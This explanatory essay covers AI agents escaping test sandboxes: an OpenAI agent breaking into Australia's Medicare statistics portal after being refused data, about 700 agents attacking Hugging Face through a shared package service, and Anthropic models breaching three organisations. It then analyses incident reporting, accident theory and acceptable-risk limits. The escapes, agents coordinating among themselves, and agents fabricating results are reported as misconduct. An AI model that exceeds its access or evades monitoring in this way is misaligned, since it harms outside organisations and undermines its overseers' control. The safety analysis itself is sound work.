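On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The first break-in happened in April, at least three months before the public heard of it.

OpenAI's agents had to find new flaws to get out of their sandbox, whereas a misconfigured test can leave a way out from the start. Better sandbox software wouldn't fix a mistake in the set-up. Before each test, a developer could run a short program that tries to reach an outside address, and cancel the test if the program succeeds.

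Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack. It found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the attack also led Anthropic to find the three breaches.

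### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. After an Australian health agency refused to give it some non-public data, the agent broke into an old statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) based on documents released to parliament.

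The portal's own defences failed, but another layer of protection kept the harm small. The portal was separate from the main Medicare system and held only aggregate figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

News of the break-in took three months to reach the Prime Minister's office:

| What happened | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI didn't notice the break-in | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
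| OpenAI knew but hadn't told the government | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| The warning made its way through the government | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of past training and test runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying it spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first read the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check.

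The delay was itself a failure, because the flaw stayed open while the only company that knew about it was still checking its facts. A requirement that OpenAI report within 72 hours of discovery, like the one New York will impose for serious incidents, would have cut the 30 days to three. But the government would still have learned of the break-in almost two months late, because a reporting deadline can't start until someone notices the incident. Better monitoring was needed during the first 54 days, and a better way to pass on warnings during the last nine.

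Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said that OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another instance of improper access. That is a large improvement if it holds up, but it is only one case and the evidence comes from OpenAI.

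### Australia's Rapid Review

The Australian government ordered a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

The review recommends that the government consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour, and cyber incidents caused by agents, within set deadlines. Piper Alderman notes that the review also proposes exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. To address the government's own failures, the review recommends that agencies have clearer rules for passing on warnings, and that they shut down or separate systems that don't need to be online, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary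 of other outlets' reports.

The review also suggests a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that a company could be guilty if its model did harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A company that had taken such steps could defend itself even though its model had failed, so the offence isn't a zero-error requirement. But it could undermine the reporting rules, because a company that isn't sure its precautions were reasonable may hesitate to report an incident that could lead to prosecution. The protections for reporting will need to be clear about what prosecutors can use.

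### Causes the incidents share

According to OpenAI's own accounts, agents in both of its incidents ran with reduced safeguards, hit a block and looked for a way around it. The company's monitoring didn't stop them either time.

OpenAI also documents how much the Hugging Face test relied on one boundary. Its engineers had restricted the sandboxes' connections, but every sandbox could reach the same package service, and many runs used the same password for it. Any agent that got through the service could tell the others how. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents was therefore a common-cause failure, stemming from a single flaw in a shared service, rather than 700 independent failures.

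Other links between the cases are inferences. The training that taught the research model to probe forbidden systems may also have influenced the agent in the Medicare case, but OpenAI's evidence for that trend concerns the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's three breaches may all have come from one faulty set-up, or from separate mistakes, which would suggest that its checks on evaluations were generally weak.

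A shared supplier could also cause the same failure at several companies. OpenAI reported the flaws in its package service to JFrog, which develops the software, and JFrog's other customers may have had the same flaws. A contractor that sets up evaluations for several developers could repeat one mistake for all of them. This is a good reason to check for shared suppliers, but it doesn't show that a shared supplier caused the breaches at both companies.

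### Poor execution or normal accidents

Many security experts would say that known security practices could have prevented these incidents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view in its title, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI could have given each run its own password and kept the tests stopped until it understood how agents had taken over the package service. The Australian government could have retired its old portal. If these experts are right, layered assurance is sound and the organisations applied it badly.

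The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

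The package service fits this theory well. OpenAI used it to keep agents away from outside sites, but the agents used it to meet and to get out. The attack was also tightly coupled once it reached Hugging Face, where agents went from compromising one program to controlling several clusters in half a day.

High reliability theory is the main answer to Perrow. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup for people as well as machines, and a willingness to let whoever knows most make urgent decisions. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have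 sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day he received a formal commendation.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found something far more alarming than a lost tool, but the test continued. They had two weeks to act before the break-in, so the early stages were not tightly coupled. Poor execution is the better explanation for this incident.

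But the restart on 7 July supports Perrow, because OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about and agents found another within about a day. High reliability theory is also based on organisations that run familiar equipment for years, while an AI developer may have a new and more persistent model every few months. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found more support for Perrow, partly because organisations that feared blame had hidden or explained away their mistakes instead of learning from them.

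A developer can act on both theories without deciding which is right in general. It can improve its response to alerts and also make sure that an escaped agent can reach very little, on the assumption that agents will one day get past the next boundary. If it can't limit the harm this way and the harm could be catastrophic, Perrow would advise against running the system.

### What case reports leave out

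The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which large developers' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users didn't want. The Hugging Face case therefore wasn't unique, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of comparable runs. The rate would be about one in 23,000 if there were a million runs, and about one in 23 million if there were a billion.

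The numerator of a failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one incident, as 700 attacking agents, or as 1,200 agents that broke the rules by communicating. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 6% of them joined the message exchange. That percentage wouldn't apply to ordinary use, because many of these agents had impossible tasks and all of them had reduced safeguards.

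The public also hears about only some incidents. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face had already announced it, and found the Medicare break-in during a wider search prompted by the first incident. A company that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose and may look safer than one that does. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data.

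Case reports give the least information about the failures that layers stopped. OpenAI mentions a few, such as an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, but gives no total. Suppose one dangerous attempt gets through all the layers in a year. If the layers stopped nine others, their joint miss rate is 10%, and if they stopped 9,999, it is 0.01%. The incident report could be identical in both cases. The Rapid Review proposes protected reporting of near misses, which could supply part of the count of stopped attempts if companies also report how many runs they searched.

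## Arguments and surveys on accepting some risk from AI

After incidents like those at Hugging Face and Medicare, a politician may find it easier to promise that AI will stay under control than to say how often it may fail. The case for saying how often has four premises:

1. Nobody can verify that a complex AI system will never make an error.
2. A rule that punishes every error encourages people to hide errors.
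3. A rule that excludes every imperfect system also excludes systems that would do less harm than what people use now.
4. Outsiders can inspect and enforce a stated limit on risk.

If these claims are true, regulators should set a limit on risk and demand evidence that a system stays within it, instead of demanding that it make no errors.

### How much evidence the premises have

The claim that nobody can verify perfection has the best support, because no number of failure-free trials can bring the upper bound on a failure rate down to zero. But a rule can be useful even if nobody can verify full compliance. Murder is illegal, although the police can't prove that nobody committed one last year. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted "Vision Zero", a long-term goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads, and planners have used it to argue for lower speed limits and safer junctions. Zero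 works as a goal there, but it wouldn't work as a condition for a driving licence, because no driver can show in advance that she will never hurt anyone.

The evidence on concealment comes mostly from workplaces. In "Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting" (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared the injury records of 38 American building contractors with workers' medical claims. Contractors had failed to record 47% of the injuries they should have recorded where workers thought managers took safety seriously, and 81% where workers thought they didn't. So concealment is common and depends on management, though the study didn't test whether a target of zero makes it worse.

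Sherratt and Dainty addressed that question more directly in "UK Construction Safety: A Zero Paradox?" (2017). They found that serious and fatal accidents were slightly more likely on the sites of large contractors with "zero harm" policies than on those of similar firms without them. They rightly advise caution about this result, because such accidents are rare and firms that do dangerous work may be more likely to adopt such policies.

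Protecting people who report mistakes can lead to many more reports. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation working group, gives figures from Denmark, where a new law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and shielded them from punishment. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law, and a year after the new system began they had filed 980. The increase gave investigators far more to learn from, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

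Nobody has run a comparable study of AI companies. A limit on risk can also encourage concealment, since a company allowed ten incidents a year has a reason to hide the eleventh. Legal protection for reporting therefore matters under either kind of rule.

The harm from waiting is easiest to show for self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves simulated road deaths in the United States if the cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average driver, or only once they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in most scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over the following decades.

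Deploying AI early can also backfire. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, as predicting that people would say "shut it down" after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The benefits would then be lost too. The argument from delay also needs a baseline to compare the new system with. Human drivers provide one for self-driving cars, but no existing system shows how much harm a far more capable AI model would prevent or cause.

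A limit helps an inspector only if it specifies what to count, as "at most one illegal pass per 1,000 stopped school buses" does. Developers' own limits are often closer to "very unlikely to cause a catastrophe", which doesn't specify what to count. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers' limits for unclear methods, inconsistent scope and a lack of outside accountability. Aviation and nuclear power show that regulators can enforce limits on risk, but not that the limits AI companies have written so far are enforceable.

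### The two steps of "Acceptable Misalignment"

Van Lier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robots that keep learning. They first argue that full alignment with human values is impossible. They point to the problems of choosing human values and building them into a machine. They add that a robot that makes its own moral choices might require something like consciousness, and could still arrive at values different from ours.

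The best argument for impossibility is that people disagree about values. If one parent wants the household robot to report when their teenager comes home late and the other wants it to keep quiet, no robot can satisfy both, however well it is engineered. This shows only that someone will be unhappy, not that anyone will be hurt. The doubts about engineering do concern harm, but they are based on what engineers can do today, so they can't establish impossibility.

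The second step is to say when the remaining risk is acceptable. It must be limited, which Van Lier and colleagues judge by its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and whether small risks add up. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair, but a catastrophic or irreversible harm isn't acceptable just because it is unlikely.

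Decision-makers must also justify the decision in public, with attention to who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. The assessment must remain open to change because conditions change. For example, playground equipment that was once safe can burn children as summers get hotter.

Each condition requires something the others don't. Suppose the company with the database agent has good backups, which limit its risk, and reviews its safety case after every incident, so its assessment can change. If it has never told its customers about the agent and won't compensate them for lost records, it still hasn't justified the risk to the people who bear it.

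However, the conditions don't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. A group of experts decides whether a risk is acceptable, unacceptable or acceptable after changes, and two careful groups could disagree. Being able to revise the assessment also helps only if people survive the early mistakes. The paper therefore proposes introducing robots in stages, first in organisations such as museums and hospitals and only later in private homes. This is sensible, but hospital patients would bear some of the early risk, and many of them can't easily leave.

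The paper leaves the work of extending the idea to language models for the future. A robot's body limits what it can do, much as a dog's does, so people can anticipate some of its failures. A software agent has no body, and what it can reach depends on its permissions and how well its sandbox works.

### When the harm is irreversible

Critics of acceptable risk object that a catastrophe can't be averaged against ordinary benefits. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example of such averaging: if mathematicians could lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Gowers, a mathematician, has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

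Someone could use the same arithmetic to defend risking extinction, because it counts only the people killed and saved. Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone but will certainly lead to medicines that save ten million lives. On average it saves more people than it kills. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, while the survivors of ten million deaths from disease could keep looking for a cure.

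One reply is that accepting some risks doesn't require averaging all of them. British regulators, for example, compare costs with benefits only below an upper limit. But catastrophes need a separate limit, in addition to the regulators' limits on individual risk. Under those limits alone, a yearly chance of 1 in a million that everyone dies at once would count as broadly acceptable, because each person's own risk would be so small.

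Another reply is that a full cost-benefit analysis may already set a very strict limit on risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone. To avoid an immediate 10% chance of extinction, this planner would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year. Even at a probability of about 1%, which the paper associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10%. These figures depend on how the model weighs survival against living standards, so they are a poor guide to how much to spend, but they show that cost-benefit analysis needn't favour accepting the risk.

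### A limit of one in 100 million a year

In testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Russell said that people would accept an extinction risk from AI of around 1 in 100 million a year, as PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports. He compared this with the background risk from asteroids.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). A 10% chance of extinction is ten million times the limit of 1 in 100 million, but the 10% is a total and the limit is per year. Spread evenly over 20 years, the 10% comes to about 0.5% a year, which is still about 500,000 times the limit.

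Russell's nuclear comparison is also less exact than it sounds. Mint reports that he cited a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for nuclear plants in Europe, while The New World gives his figure as 1 in a million for a meltdown. The American target for reactor damage is less strict, at 1 in 10,000. The case for Russell's limit therefore has to depend on the severity of extinction rather than on nuclear practice.

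No one could test whether a system meets this limit, because by the rule of three the test would require about 300 million years without an extinction. A developer would instead have to argue from the system's design, and any chance of a mistake in that argument would count towards the risk. The argument might be easy to make for a database agent with narrow permissions. For a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, the limit would amount to a ban until researchers understand such systems far better.

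Russell seems to accept some risk from AI. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares his approach to a barrier across a racetrack that opens only when a developer has demonstrated the necessary safety properties. He doesn't demand proof of zero risk, and he points out that aircraft makers and drug companies must also show their products are safe before selling them.

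The best objection to his number is that AI might lower other extinction risks. If a model added a risk of 1 in 10 million a year but reduced the risk from engineered pandemics by ten times as much, keeping it off the market would make extinction more likely. A developer who relies on this argument should also have to provide evidence of the reduction, which nobody has yet.

The British Prime Minister's principle that humans "must always retain control" is stricter than Russell's limit if it means that control may never fail. The principle can also mean that nobody may deliberately give up control, for instance by letting a model approve changes to its own training. Developers can follow that rule, and inspectors can check that they do. The four guardrails in the statement from 10 Downing Street fit the second reading better. They include telling governments and the public about the risks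 and letting independent experts check how developers manage them. Neither would be needed if nothing could go wrong. The government hopes to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year.

### Consent and fairness

Most people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe have not agreed to the risk. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell accuses governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

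Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because a strict right to refuse would amount to a demand for zero risk. If every pedestrian could veto every car, nobody could drive. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued instead that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel.

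The database company could pass this test by sharing its savings with customers and compensating them for losses. The maker of a frontier model would find it much harder to pass, because a catastrophe would kill people who never use the model as well as its shareholders. Wider access to the benefits would help, but people still could not opt out of the risk.

Koessler and colleagues note that rules for accepting risk can follow principles of utility, fairness or human rights, and that the people who write them rarely say which. The choice can change which system is acceptable. Suppose one warehouse robot would kill ten people a year, with the risk spread evenly among a million customers and passers-by, and another would kill five, all of them among 1,000 workers. The second robot is better if we count only deaths. But each worker would face a 1 in 200 risk of being killed each year, so a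 rule that limits every individual's yearly risk to 1 in 1,000 would forbid it.

### When the probabilities are guesses

A numerical limit on risk is of little use if the estimate is a guess. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Musk at about 20% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. LeCun calls any such number a wild guess, though he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People also use "doom" for different outcomes, from extinction to the collapse of civilisation.

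Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked and how. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60% among the audience of an event at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey.

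More structured methods don't remove the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical safeguards, only five did. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years:

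1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

They aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. The study's examples of a catastrophe also include $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than its other example, a million deaths. The ratings can help governments decide which risks to address first but can't show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million.

Russell would reply that uncertainty counts against the developer, because nobody can show that a risk is low enough without being able to estimate it. This argument is persuasive for a system that could plausibly cause extinction, but if applied more widely it would block almost any new technology, since nobody can rule out every far-fetched disaster.

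An essay in the Breakthrough Journal suggests examining how a catastrophe would happen. Its writers, who are sceptical of p(doom), want safety rules to focus on catastrophes in general, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived. Tracing each path to catastrophe step by step, as in the example of the billion-dollar cyberattack, makes guesses easier to check. The final estimate will still be rough, so the risk limit needs a margin of safety, as Newman and colleagues recommend.

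### Limits under competition

A company that sets its own limit can loosen it when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows that this risk is real. Russell says in The Straits Times that the heads of the main AI companies want to stop the race, but investors would fire them if they stopped alone. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, writes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did.

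This is a good argument against letting companies set their own limits, but not against having limits at all. A company under the same pressure would also find ways around a zero-error rule, for example by defining "error" narrowly. The better remedy is for someone outside the companies to set a limit that binds all competitors, as the Commons committee proposed for Britain.

Governments compete too, and Google's Karan Bhatia warned at a conference in Singapore that companies may move to countries with more favourable rules, Computer Weekly reports. One country's limit can protect its own people from a bad recruitment system or an unsafe car, but not from a virus or a model that escapes in another country. Limits for harms that cross borders therefore depend most on international agreement.

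### What people say they would accept

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", a study of 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. The participants rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable. They considered most of the current risks too high. They would accept more risk from activities that were voluntary, familiar or more beneficial. Dread also affected their judgments, and they especially dreaded nuclear power.

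The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the results help explain why people might judge AI more strictly than driving. Participants were less tolerant of risks that were new, unavoidable or catastrophic, and a risk from AI could be all three.

Survey respondents also set strict standards for self-driving cars. In "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?", Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half would readily accept the risk only if it were about one-hundredth of the current traffic risk. Waymo has about one-sixth as many injury crashes as its human benchmark. If injuries are a fair guide, its cars would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

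Part of the reason may be that people overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that this tendency, along with a distrust of algorithms, made people reluctant to use self-driving cars unless they were extremely safe. A driver who wrongly believes she is far better than average may reject a car that would make her safer.

### Polls on AI rules in 2026

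Americans broadly want more caution with AI. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In a later AP-NORC poll, 64% called its development "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

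AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more useful for comparing limits with bans, because it made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
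| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

Most voters thus preferred rules to a ban, but they also preferred a ban to having no rules. A poll that offered only a ban or no rules would have made the public look far more hostile to AI.

The wording probably increased support for the standards. The survey described them as guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, while the option without regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join. In another part of the survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one didn't mention what the guarantee would cost or whether it was possible.

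Other polls did mention a tradeoff. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Gallup found a preference for keeping safety rules even if they slow development, but didn't ask which rules. According to Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed it up. But 69% also said it was important to keep competing with China.

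None of these results shows what probability of harm a regulator should allow. Someone who wants mandatory standards could accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or insist on 1 in 100 million.

### Why tolerance doesn't settle what is permissible

Even a poll that asked people for a number couldn't settle how much AI risk is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative, and a majority may accept a risk that falls on a minority. If 90% of a company's customers liked its cheap AI agent but the agent tended to delete the records of the other 10%, the majority's approval wouldn't justify those losses.

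Public refusal isn't decisive either. If people rejected every self-driving car that wasn't 100 times safer than a human driver, some of them would die in crashes that the rejected cars would have avoided. American polls also leave out most of the people an AI catastrophe would affect, including those not yet born.

Surveys still matter because a decision about other people's safety should take those people's views into account. Surveys can show that people care about dread and fairness as well as the number of deaths. They can also show a regulator what it needs to explain. If a regulator sets a limit that most people consider too loose, it owes them its reasons and a way to challenge those reasons.

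### Prohibitions for some harms, limits for others

The two sides overlap more than their slogans suggest. Russell, who wants a barrier against extinction, also asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV. Van Lier and colleagues, who accept that failures will happen, would still forbid the use of a robot whose risk nobody can credibly limit. In Computer Weekly, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI suggests that companies decide how closely to monitor an agent based on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible and what it has access to.

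A scheme along these lines could look like this:

| Harm | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Misspelt labels and other mistakes that staff can easily correct | The company monitors the error rate and fixes common causes |
| Permanent loss of customers' records | A numerical limit, tested backups and compensation |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people | A ban on systems made for this purpose |
| A pandemic or loss of control over a powerful system | No development or release without strong evidence that the risk is below a very strict limit |

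*Taking control* (2023) proposed a similar division based on the computing power used in training. An international body would forbid development above a high threshold. Between that threshold and a lower one, developers would have to give evidence that the risk was below an acceptable level. Most AI development would fall below both thresholds and continue as before. The same structure would work with capability thresholds.

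The main remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows whether a system belongs in the last row of the table. Russell would keep it off the market until its developer shows that it is safe. The Breakthrough Journal's writers would focus more on how people might misuse it, because they see little evidence that AI systems act on their own motives. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, expects that after another shocking incident, campaigners will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence".

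Such a ban may be conditional, like the one in the AI Policy Institute's survey, which would last until research proves more powerful systems safe. If "proves" means certainty, the ban would be permanent. If it means evidence that the risk is below a stated limit, lawmakers would still have to choose the limit.
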